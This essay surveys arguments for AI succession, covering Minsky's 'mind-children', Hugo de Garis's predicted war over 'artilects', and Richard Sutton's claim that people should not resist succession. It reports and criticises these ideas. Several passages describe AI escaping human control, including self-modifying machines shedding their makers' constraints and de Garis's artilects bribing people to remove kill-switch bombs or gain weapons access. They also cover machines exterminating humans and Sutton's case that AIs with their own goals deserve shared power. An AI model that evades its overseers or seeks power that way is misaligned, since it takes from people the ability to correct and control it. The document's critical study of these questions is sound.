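Minsky relied on nanotechnology for the construction, which meant building things by placing individual atoms and molecules. His reading list includes *Nanosystems* by K. Eric Drexler, who had been his doctoral student. If a brain has a trillion parts, a million machines that each assemble a thousand parts a second could build it in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A brain with a hundred trillion parts, to match his own figure for the synapses, would still take only 28 hours. The machines could also copy themselves. If each machine, including the new copies, made one copy a week, a single machine would become a billion after 30 weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but Minsky takes for granted a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom.

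Events in the computer chips of 1994 already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so Minsky thought that we could design our "mind-children" to think a million times faster than we do. Such a mind would do a year's worth of thinking in 31.5 seconds, which is Minsky's "half a minute", and 114 years' worth in an hour, longer than nearly any human life. At a million times Landauer's rate, it could learn all of Shakespeare in just over a minute. A question that took a person ten seconds to ask would seem to it to last almost four months.

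Fast components do not guarantee a fast mind, since a computer may need many steps to do what a nerve cell does in one. But Minsky had plenty of room for error. A mind only a thousand times faster than ours would still do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

### Who inherits

Minsky asks whether machines will replace us, and answers that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He prefers Moravec's idea of machines as mind children. But Moravec forecasts that these successors will come mostly from robot companies, while most people live on their pensions. Minsky expects the successors to be largely ourselves, rebuilt a part at a time until nothing of the original is left. The present human body would disappear, but the people who had those bodies may carry on.

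Besides people with rebuilt brains, Minsky writes about minds that never had a human body. Parents now conceive children by chance, he says, but someday people could design them, and new brains need not start out knowing as little as ours do. He asks how many of these mind-children we should produce, what they should know and who should decide. His answer to whether machines will replace us fits the rebuilt people much better than the designed minds. A woman whose artificial brain keeps her memories and habits may have survived, but she has not survived if she dies and a designed mind takes over her work.

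Minsky says little about people who would decline the offer. When he informally polled several audiences about his ideas, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years wouldn't be boring, and what one would do after outliving one's friends. Minsky was amazed, and wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous, having little to lose. His scientist friends, though, could think of enough unsolved problems to fill many centuries. He took more seriously the objection that the old must die so that the young can weed out their worn-out ideas, but replied that if humans are near their intellectual limits, the young will be cut off from larger ideas too. He expects most people to fear the change but does not say what will become of them, whereas Moravec left the Earth, for a while, to those who stayed human.

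Minsky ends "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" by answering the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children." He adds that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of all the creatures that took part in evolution, and that our job is to keep their work from ending in "meaningless waste". He writes as if we owed it to our ancestors to continue evolution, whereas Moravec wanted it to continue because he found it interesting.

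Good had valued a world of unconscious machines at zero, and Minsky dismissed the worry behind that figure. He held that every proof that machines cannot feel or understand assumes what it sets out to prove, the existence of a magical spark with no detectable properties. In his view, human thought has many ingredients, none of them special. People are flexible because they represent the same thing in several ways and can switch when one way fails, whereas a typical program of his day had only one representation and broke down when it failed. If you saw a machine switch like that, he wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious". Perhaps we would, but an onlooker's impression doesn't settle Good's question of whether anyone would be there to take an interest.

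### Whether it would be the same person

Replacing someone's brain might kill them and leave a machine with their memories. Minsky partly accepts this objection, saying that a brain transplant would not work because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". By the same reasoning, he can reply that a new brain that preserves them would preserve you, whatever it is made of. He is not very worried about small losses either. If surgeons replaced a worn-out region with fresh cells, the knowledge stored there would be gone, but he thinks we probably store each piece of knowledge in several places and forms, so the new part could learn from the rest.

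The reply works best when the replacement is gradual, because at each step most of the old brain is still there to train the new part. It is much less convincing if the machines build a complete copy while the patient is still alive. The copy has all the patient's knowledge and processes, so by Minsky's test it is the patient. Yet the original patient would have every reason to object to being disposed of. The essay does not consider this case.

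Minsky had applied the same test to himself a year earlier, in a conversation with the science journalist John Horgan at MIT in May 1993. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that Minsky was enthusiastic about converting people into digital form. Minsky said that with a backup copy of himself, he could try dangerous things such as LSD or religious faith. He would also have loved to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, but he doubted that this was possible, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then be Ma.

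Horgan takes this as an astonishing admission that minds are irreducible and unknowable, but it looks more like Minsky consistently applying his view that people are their knowledge and processes. That view causes trouble for his plans to improve people. If acquiring the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's memories would put an end to Minsky, it is hard to see how much he could add to his own mind and survive. In the 1994 essay he imagines a scheme that would review two people's minds and compile a merged one, which by the same reasoning would be neither of them.

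### "You're a racist, in other words"

The remark in Horgan's title came after he asked Minsky, in a question about the end of science, what frontiers would remain if scientists found a final theory of the mind. Minsky called the worry "pitiful" and said that although humans may be approaching their limits, we would soon create machines that could go on doing science. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky called him a racist. Horgan looked for irony in his face and found none. Minsky went on to say that the important thing was for us to grow and "not to remain in our own present stupid state", and that humans were just "dressed up chimpanzees".

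Minsky objected that Horgan had sorted scientists by what they are made of, and Larry Page's later charge of "speciesism" is much the same. But Horgan had asked what would be left for people to discover. He had not claimed that machines would do worse science or deserved less, and wanting people to make discoveries themselves is not prejudice against machines.

Minsky uses "us" as loosely here as in the essay, since humans are to grow partly by making something else. Horgan gives two slightly different versions of what came next, neither of them a direct quotation. In the 2026 text, we should dedicate ourselves to creating beings smarter than us. In the version Horgan posted when Minsky died in 2016, our task is to evolve and to create such beings, which is closer to what Minsky published in 1994.

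### The Life article

Minsky's most notorious remarks appeared earlier, in a Life magazine feature of 20 November 1970 about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll up it and shove a block off the top. In the feature, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach reports that Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that this timetable was somewhat wishful, and many of them said they would need 15 years.

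In the same article Minsky says that once computers got control we might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". He meant this as a warning, though the line can read as a cheerful welcome when quoted alone. He and his colleague Seymour Papert argued that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. Minsky said that people could not simply switch off a system that ran a country's economy or defence, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind. He had told the Pentagon, which was paying for most of the research, that "we are getting into very dangerous country".

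Minsky sounded different when Darrach asked whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. "And why not?" he replied, smiling. The brain, he said, was just a computer that happened to be made out of meat. He accepted human obsolescence, but less emphatically than Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory. Eighteen years before *Mind Children*, Quillian told Darrach he hoped that people and machines would collaborate, but said that if they had to choose sides, "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

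### How literally to take him

Minsky later insisted that Life had misquoted his forecast, and some of the evidence supports him. Three years earlier he had predicted only that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which is much longer than eight years. Darrach was also careless with names, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelling Shakey throughout. But Minsky was similarly optimistic decades later. In an interview with Discover about his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he said that with five good programmers he could probably build the thinking machine it describes in three to five years. He had been more cautious in between. American Heritage quotes him in 1982 calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

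Minsky enjoyed being provocative. Before the 1993 interview, a former associate begged Horgan not to exploit this habit. The associate asked him to check that Minsky was serious and to print nothing outrageous unless Minsky had repeated it three times. Minsky had encouraged a similar freedom in his laboratory's early research memos. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, he recalls that the group's strategy was "to be unscholarly", on the assumption that nearly everything it did was new and needed little caution or double-checking.

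The associate's rule is a good one, and the forecast of three to eight years, the remark about pets and the accusation of racism all fail it. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes Minsky as saying as early as 1961 that we were on the threshold of an era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines, but this forecast doesn't show that he welcomed the prospect.

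Minsky repeatedly said that he wanted humans to have successors smarter than themselves. He said it to Horgan in 1993, published it in an essay in 1994 and repeated it to Discover, where he said that humans "are not the end of evolution" and that there was no point in making just another person. The reasons he gave Discover were more practical than the essay's. There would be more old people, and somebody would have to do their housework and grow the vegetables. The sun might die or we might wreck the planet, and then we would need better physicists and engineers than ourselves, or "our culture could disappear". When the interviewer asked how a perfect artificial brain would differ from a real one, Minsky said that it wouldn't die. He explained that some people believe you should die and others think dying is a nuisance, and that he was in the second group.

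## Hugo de Garis and the war over building godlike machines

Minsky said little about people who would refuse to become machines, but Hugo de Garis expected them to fight. He believed that late in this century, a war between people who want to build artilects, his term for godlike machines, and people determined to stop them would kill billions. He held this belief while trying to build the first precursors of artilects himself.

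De Garis developed the argument over nearly twenty years. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), a philosophy paper he wrote in May 1989, already has two factions, "Cosmists" and "Terras", and a conflict between them on "a planetary and military scale", but it gives no death toll. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book-length draft, added a death toll, a physical estimate of how far artilects could surpass us, and a story of how the fighting might start. The finished book came out in 2005. A short paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, also titled *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), condensed the case and gave a third camp, the Cyborgs, equal standing.

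### Why he thought control impossible

In the 1989 paper de Garis compares his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard at first about what splitting the uranium atom might lead to. An atomic bomb, he remarks, is at least "totally stupid", whereas an artilect would be clever and able to change itself. He pictures it making random alterations to parts of its own brain and keeping the ones that worked. But a machine that alters its own highest-level structures has no higher level from which to judge the result. Living things have the same problem, and their only test is survival. If artilects end up with that test too, any sympathy for humans that their builders gave them would last only until some alteration removed it. If materials ran short, they might decide to lighten the "ecological load" by getting rid of humans, the hungriest of the inferior species.

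De Garis called it naive to expect artilects to obey, and he thought Asimov's laws were useless for machines that experiment on themselves. In the 1990s Moravec still relied on a version of those laws.

Part of de Garis's case is a matter of definition, though. He accepted that people would build machines that were both intelligent and docile, but said that these were not artilects "according to my conception of the word". His claim that somebody would also build intelligent machines that were not docile needs evidence, and for this he pointed to military rivalry. He argued that no great power would dare to stop, in case the other side made smarter robot soldiers.

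### The arithmetic of a godlike machine

De Garis said that artilects could exceed humans by a factor of trillions of trillions. In the 2008 paper de Garis gets there in four steps:

- Engineers had been doubling the number of transistors on a chip every year or two since the 1960s. If they kept this up until about 2020, one atom could store one bit. An object the size of an apple has about 10²⁴ atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros, or a trillion trillion), so it could store 10²⁴ bits.
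- An atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. All the atoms together could therefore make 10³⁹ switches a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰.
- The brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second. That makes 10¹⁶ bits a second.
- Dividing 10⁴⁰ by 10¹⁶ gives 10²⁴.

De Garis also saw no reason to stop at the size of an apple. By his estimate, an artilect as big as an asteroid would manage 10⁵² bits a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. The 2001 draft gives 10⁵⁵. With ratios this large, neither that thousandfold difference nor any dispute over his figure for the brain matters much to the comparison.

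Heat matters much more. A computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, and ordinary circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules a bit. An apple-sized machine erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a circuit would explode. He proposed reversible computing, which uses gates with as many outputs as inputs and so destroys no information. The machine computes its answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to where it started. This is sound in principle, but he writes as if it eliminated heat altogether, and with it any limit on size. If the apple-sized machine erased only a trillionth as many bits,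 it would still give off 30 megawatts.

He also expected artilects to be quantum computers, which he thought made his numbers far too small. A register of N quantum bits can be in a blend of 2ᴺ states, and de Garis took this to mean the machine could try all 2ᴺ possibilities in a single step. But measuring the register gives only one result. Quantum computers offer large speedups on some problems, such as factoring large numbers, and little or none on many others.

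De Garis's argument is weakest in its step from switching to intelligence. He denied colleagues' accusations that he assumed enough hardware would think by itself. By 2008 he could point out that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second and still far from intelligent. He expected neuroscientists to supply what was missing once they had molecule-sized robots to explore the brain. He also argued that building an intelligent machine must be possible because a pregnant woman's body turns food into an intelligent, conscious creature. This showed, he reasoned, that matter can be arranged to think and that science can eventually copy the arrangement.

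That is a good reason to expect machines as clever as people, but it doesn't show how much cleverer a machine becomes when it switches faster. In the 2001 draft de Garis supposes that ten billion people double human knowledge every ten years. He puts their combined thinking over that time at 10³⁵ bits and concludes that an asteroid processing 10⁵⁵ bits a second could make 10²⁰ such doublings every second. But much of those ten years is spent waiting for crops to grow, patients to recover and telescopes to collect light, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten the wait. Still, the dispute he foresaw doesn't depend on machines being trillions of times more capable than people, because a machine a thousand times more capable would present much the same choice.

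### The case for building them

Of the six arguments de Garis gives the Cosmists, three are mostly reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them. These are that humans are curious by nature and will grow bored once everyone is rich, that industries making clever machines will become too big to stop, and that armies, above all those of China and the United States, will not let a rival get ahead.

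He calls the first of the three arguments the "big picture". A human lives about eighty years on one planet, orbiting one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. An artilect need never die, could leave the Earth, and might understand things about the universe that no human brain can. Some Cosmists will say that one such being is worth a trillion trillion people. The second and third are religious. De Garis thought every traditional faith was superstition but felt the pull of religion more strongly as his friends began to die. Artilects would be gods that a scientist could both believe in and help to make.

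De Garis makes his case best with a story. An alien with godlike powers visits the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled life. Plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. If that was a tragedy, stopping at human beings might be one too, even though we can imagine what we would be missing no better than the bacteria could. He adds that evolution was bad for the bacteria, since many-celled creatures ate them in vast numbers.

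The story makes it plausible that the world can lose something great with nobody there to notice. It is less convincing as an argument for taking the risk, because people, unlike bacteria, have plans, love their children, care about being killed and can refuse. The argument also depends on artilects having something like our experience of music. De Garis, unlike Good, takes for granted that they would be conscious.

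De Garis's "big picture" argument has a different fault. He is right that humanity's disappearance would not matter to the universe, but neither would the disappearance of the artilects, since even one the size of an asteroid would be a speck in the galaxy. If being small and unnoticed makes human lives worthless, it makes the artilects' lives worthless too. If intelligence is what gives a life its worth, the size of the galaxy is irrelevant.

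In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the writing of Moravec, de Garis and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and looked forward to a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new and purified bodies. The resemblance doesn't show that the modern hopes are false. De Garis himself called Cosmism "a scientist's religion", and his final war between two irreconcilable camps fits the pattern closely. But an apocalypse promises that the faithful will be saved, whereas de Garis expected to die in bed before any artilect existed and thought his grandchildren would probably be killed.

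### The case for stopping them

The Terran case rests on what nobody can know about artilects, and de Garis's own laboratory methods supplied the best evidence for it. For his doctorate in Brussels he used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to make a stick figure walk. A network of 16 simulated neurons controlled the angles of the figure's legs. Each neuron was connected to all 16, making 256 connections, and eight bits set the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network. In de Garis's account, the program starts with perhaps a hundred random strings and tests the network each one describes. It copies the strings whose figures walk farthest, discards the rest, and makes random changes to the copies. After hundreds of rounds the figure walks.

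De Garis bred his neural networks, selecting them by score, and usually didn't try to find out how they worked. This method lets people build things too complicated for anyone to design, but they can't say what those things will do in a new situation. He thought that only this method could produce a brain with a quadrillion connections, and he expected the Terrans to argue that no Cosmist could therefore put a number on the risk of extermination. Engineers today mostly train networks through small adjustments instead of breeding them, but the argument still applies because they don't design the inner workings of the resulting systems either.

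One reader wrote to de Garis suggesting a bomb inside every artilect. He replied that a clever artilect would know about the bomb and could offer somebody money or a cure for cancer to remove it. An artilect that ran on a network would have no single place to put a bomb, and shutting down the whole network might ruin millions of people, much as Minsky had warned in 1970. Another reader proposed never giving machines access to weapons, but de Garis thought artilects could get that access with the same bribes.

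The Terrans also argue that building artilects is unfair, because Cosmists would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Having the Cosmists move to another planet first wouldn't solve this, because the artilects could come back. De Garis himself suggested such a move in 1989 and recognized the same problem.

The Terrans then argue that only zero risk is acceptable, and that killing a few million Cosmists to achieve it would be justified, just as a householder may shoot a burglar who is murdering the family. This goes too far, because the householder can see the attack happening. The Terrans, by their own argument, cannot tell whether the risk is large or tiny, yet they would start a purge that was certain to kill people. De Garis replies that humanity is more likely to survive a human war than a decision by artilects to exterminate it. He is probably right, but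 the war would be certain, and the artilects might never make that decision.

### The people in between

The Cyborgists want to become godlike artilects themselves by adding parts to their own brains, which is close to what Minsky hoped for. Some of them think that if everyone did the same, there would be nobody left to fight. De Garis at first counted them among the Cosmists to keep his story simple, until correspondents complained.

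De Garis thought it naive, and used his arithmetic to show why. A few cubic centimetres of material that stores one bit per atom would fit inside a skull almost without enlarging it, and the human brain would then supply only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the thinking. He imagines a young mother having a piece the size of a grain of sugar put into her baby's head. The child looks the same, but hardly any of its thoughts are human, and in effect she has killed it. The Terrans would hate such an "artilect in human disguise" as much as any machine, and fear it more, because they could not pick it out in a crowd.

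This is a difficulty for Minsky, who held that people survive as long as their knowledge and processes do. In de Garis's cyborg, that knowledge and those processes survive but hardly count. De Garis concluded that if he became an artilect quickly, his old self would in a sense die, so he might as well build one from scratch and think of it as his child.

A Cyborgist can answer that nobody has to add the whole grain at once. Someone who got used to each small addition before making the next might remain recognisable for a long while. De Garis's political objection is harder to answer. The clash disappears only if everybody changes at about the same rate, but rich countries could afford the additions first, and many people would never want them.

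### From a quarrel to billions of dead

De Garis admits that his path to war is speculation. In the 2001 draft it begins in the home, with robots that clean, teach and keep lonely people company. Each year's model is cleverer than the last, and owners start to ask how clever the makers will let the robots get. Then perhaps a household robot poisons its owners' drinks, or robot soldiers get out of control. Governments ban any further rise in machine intelligence, and fanatics sabotage laboratories and assassinate researchers. Some countries hold out for a while because their economies depend on the industry, but eventually every government is Terran.

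The surviving Cosmists form a secret society and set up an asteroid colony of a few hundred people, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, where they work on artilects and on weapons such as plagues of molecule-sized robots. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other. De Garis leaves out the asteroid in the 2008 paper, in which the Terrans seize the world government that he expects by mid-century and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs, and the Cosmists, who expected the attack, hit back.

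Like Moravec, de Garis expected most people to put up with the machines as long as they were useful, so his story depends on the disaster, or a series of them, to alarm people. This is plausible enough, but a disaster that turned everyone against artilects would leave the Cosmists few and without allies, making the two sides too unequal for a world war. In the 2001 version, a few hundred colonists can kill billions only because de Garis gives them a powerful enough weapon.

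De Garis compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism over who should own capital, and thinks this one will be more bitter because the survival of the species is at stake. But the comparison weakens his prediction of war. Although capitalist and communist powers fought many smaller wars and came close to a major one, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, because each feared the other's weapons. Cosmists and Terrans would have the same reason to hold back.

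His figure for the dead comes from a graph of major wars. About one million people died in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If the toll of the Second World War was 75 million, the number had grown 75-fold in about 130 years, and growth at the same rate for another 140 years gives nearly eight billion. But the line runs through only three wars, all chosen for their size. It also leaves out the eight decades since 1945, in which weapons became far deadlier and no war killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At most, we can use the graph to estimate how many people would die in a great war late in this century, whatever it was about, but not to predict whether one will happen.

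The objection de Garis took most seriously came from a reader, who pointed out that if machines improved fast enough, the question would be settled before people had time to form factions. De Garis agreed that the outcome depended on the time between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point where their progress exploded. If that took only a few years, there would be no debate and no war between humans, though there might be a war between humans and artilects, which by his account might be worse. He was confident that it would take decades because the brain is so complicated, and guessed that researchers would need at least fifty years even to begin to make real achievements. Machines that could hold a fluent conversation arrived in about twenty years.

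He also considered eight ways the catastrophe might not happen and rejected most of them. He found it most plausible that a group of Cosmists would escape into space and build artilects that then left the solar system in search of something more interesting. But he thought even this was unlikely, because the billions of people on Earth would sooner or later invent a missile fast enough to catch the Cosmists. He invited readers to send him a better idea so that he could sleep better at night.

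### The show of hands

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. The first audience split about evenly, and later votes ranged from 40/60 to 60/40. He at first suspected that people new to the subject were voting more or less at random. To test this, he changed his talks to emphasize the horrors of the war and the strength of the Terran case, but the votes stayed near the middle. De Garis concluded that individual people are torn over the question, as he was.

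His test could not separate the two explanations, because people who vote at random will keep splitting evenly whatever the speaker tells them. The spread of the results is also about what chance would produce. If 25 people each tossed a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about three times in four, and with a hundred people it nearly always would. He gives no counts, his audiences had chosen to hear a man who builds artificial brains talk about godlike machines, and voting yes had no consequences for them. The votes do show that many people in such audiences were willing to accept, in front of others, a risk of human extinction for the sake of something greater. They can't show what the public thinks, and de Garis believed that most people would side with the Terrans when they actually had to choose.

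De Garis also took the even split as a sign that the war would be more bitter. If he is right that most voters feel strongly both ways, it suggests the opposite, because people who see the other side's case so clearly would be reluctant to fight in an army that meant to exterminate that side.

### "Privately I'm Cosmist"

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without choosing between them, until friends told him it was hypocritical to ask humanity to choose without choosing himself. He chose the Cosmists. He admitted that even his names for the camps favoured them, since "Terran" was meant to sound inward-looking. Yet he also wrote that a complete Cosmist would quietly do the work and never warn anyone. "So publicly I'm Terran", he wrote in the 2001 draft, and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He called his state of mind schizophrenic, by which he meant torn. He would lie awake thinking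 of the grand things artilects could do, then wake in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants as vermin. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, so he knew something of what genocide does to a family.

De Garis was much less cheerful than Moravec. Both men wanted the machines to come and thought they probably would, whatever anyone did. But Moravec could tell people that they would lose nothing important, because the robots would be their children. De Garis sometimes called an artilect his offspring too, but he took no comfort from it, since an artilect might feel no more for its makers than we feel for a mosquito. He said that human extinction would be "the worst calamity in human history", and leaned towards running the risk anyway. He took the objections more seriously than Moravec did, and that makes his position harder to defend,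 because he expected a massacre while Moravec thought nobody would really die.

De Garis's machines were far less capable than the ones he warned about. In Kyoto in 1993 he announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By that year he had a special-purpose computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, which could evolve circuits of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds each. It had room for some 75 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. Four of these machines existed, and his team was using one to test whether it could evolve circuits that detected which way a line was moving. Some of the circuits failed to evolve. He had no complete brain to show, and impatient journalists kept reminding him of it. By 2008 he was in Xiamen, directing a four-year "China-Brain Project" that aimed to combine 15,000 evolved circuits on a budget of three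 million yuan.

An internet newsletter called de Garis a "bona fide technoquack" for warning of a war that he himself was setting in motion. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom he had asked to write a book about the ethics of artilects, told him that he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed both remarks in the draft. He later published antisemitic writings, which have further damaged his reputation.

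De Garis answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that human-level machines were decades away and that, until then, artificial brains would take over dull and dangerous work. He said the research would continue without him. He also argued that the people who build a technology see what is coming before anyone else, so they have a duty to speak up while the public can still forbid the technology.

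The last point is a fair defence of the warning, but it conflicts with his work. De Garis argued that once artificial brains became the world's largest industry, economic and military momentum would make them almost impossible to stop. Yet he dreamed of national projects that would spend billions building them, and hoped to design a new machine every four or five years until he retired. He wanted humanity to have a choice, but he was trying to bring about the conditions that, by his own account, would make it too late to choose.

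De Garis asked himself whether he would continue his work if he were certain it would lead to billions of deaths. The "cold Cosmist side" of him said yes, because the universe is indifferent to a speck like humanity, but the rest of him found the idea repulsive. He wrote that he, like everyone else, would have to learn to live with the dilemma.

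## The endorsements of the 2020s

De Garis lost sleep over his choice, but the people who endorsed succession in the 2020s seem to have been less troubled by theirs. The rest of the field also had more reason to listen to them. One had won the Turing Award, another had co-founded Google, and a third was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI models. Journalists often quote them together, but they agree on less than the quotations suggest, and only one has set out a full argument in public.

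### Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. He has been a professor at the University of Alberta since 2003, and from 2017 to 2023 he also worked for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Richard S. Sutton*). He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, his co-author on the subject's standard textbook, according to Amii, the Alberta research institute Sutton advises. When he lectured at MIT in 2026, Daniela Rus, who directs its computer science and AI laboratory, called him "a consistent and provocative voice on the big questions in AI" (The Tech, 2026).

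Sutton was talking about human extinction by 2015. In a talk that year, quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, then asked whether it was so bad that humans were "not the final form of intelligent life in the universe". His undated slides *Creating Human-level AI* cover whether, when and how people will build human-level AI, and end with "The hard problem: Sharing power".

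Sutton returned to sharing power with AIs at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, while DeepMind still employed him. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to choose them. He argued that people with different goals mostly live together, so AIs with their own goals might live peacefully with us. He did not want every system to have its own goals, and gave self-driving cars as an exception. But he thought that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. Moravec had been content to keep robots in bondage because an engineer can build a robot that enjoys it. Anyone who agrees with Sutton has to explain why a robot that enjoys its bondage is still wronged.

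In July 2023 Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", since our understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He therefore holds four attitudes that people often conflate, since he expects succession, accepts it, welcomes it, and does research meant to produce the machines that would succeed us.

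### Four steps to inevitability

Sutton gave his reasons for expecting succession in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) includes the transcript. The argument goes:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
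3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's).
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

It follows, he says, that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion.

Sutton's argument relies on the absence of a world government to rule out a worldwide ban, as Moravec's relied on competition between companies and countries. But countries can agree to give up one particular thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while agreeing on very little else. Sutton could fairly point out that France and China went on testing for years. Still, a treaty that some countries don't join can delay something for a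 long time, and his argument includes no dates.

Few people who build AI would now dispute that researchers will understand intelligence and go beyond the human level. The claim that intelligence brings power is more doubtful. Sutton uses John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Money and influence help with almost any goal, so whoever is better at achieving goals will tend to acquire both. But land, armies, friends and getting there first also help people achieve goals, and the cleverest people do not run the world. Sutton himself reminded Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

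Sutton could fairly reply that people differ little in intelligence, and an army easily outweighs a small advantage. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, but their future still depends on what humans decide. This makes his claim plausible if the gap between machines and people becomes very large and the machines want something that power would help them get. It is not certain, because people might build very intelligent machines whose main goal was to serve them.

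Sutton's forecast is also very broad. It would come true whether people's great-grandchildren ran the world using implants or died because machines needed the land.

It also fits badly with what Sutton said in Toronto. People with different goals live together partly because none of them is strong enough to ignore all the others. If the most intelligent things end up with the power, that balance disappears, and whether humans live in peace will depend on the machines' goals. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with Sutton in Toronto, said that the historical record holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is right only if extermination has to be deliberate. The sailors who landed on Mauritius did not plan to wipe out the dodo, but it went extinct. Sutton wondered aloud to Patel whether we might be like the Neanderthals,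 giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. The example weakens his case, because Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors, and they vanished some thousands of years after our ancestors reached Europe.

### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

Sutton sometimes makes the forecast and welcomes it in the same sentence. In *The future of AI* (2026), his summary of a talk he gave at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February 2026, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that in that case we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

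The words "in which case" do not justify the step from inevitability to pride. Everyone alive today will die, and it may be wise to face this calmly, but that does not make death an achievement to be proud of. People also work hard to delay death and make it less painful. Likewise, even if succession is inevitable, people can still influence whether it comes in 2040 or 2400, and whether it comes gently or by massacre. Inevitability is a reason not to try to prevent something altogether, but it gives little reason to stop trying to shape it.

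Sutton did better with Patel, because he separated the question of what is inevitable from the question of what is good. He said his four steps left room for good and bad outcomes, and that he was trying to be realistic about the situation and ask how we should feel about it. He then gave reasons for feeling good that do not depend on inevitability.

He began by saying that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that working out what intelligence is would be a great success for both science and the humanities. That is true, but it is a reason to be pleased with the understanding, not with whatever people then do with it. Physicists could be proud of having understood nuclear fission without being pleased about the bombing of Hiroshima.

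Sutton takes what he calls "the point of view of the universe", in which dust made stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He describes humans, animals and plants as replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how they work, as when we have children without understanding intelligence. Now we are beginning to design intelligent things, which will be able to design others, and he thinks we should be proud of starting this stage.

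Sutton's appeal to the big picture has the same difficulty as de Garis's. The judgment that planets are better than dust comes from Sutton, not the universe, because he finds some things more interesting than others, as Moravec did. The claim that we will understand the designed minds also has a problem. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods which learn, and which improve as computers get faster, eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. The systems he hopes for will learn nearly everything they know from experience, so their makers, like de Garis with the networks he bred, may have little idea what the machines have learned, which would leave them in much the same position as parents.

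Sutton said it is "our choice" whether to call AIs part of humanity. He said we could call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or say that they are not us and be horrified. He was puzzled that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. Patel replied that calling them part of humanity would not settle much, because Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

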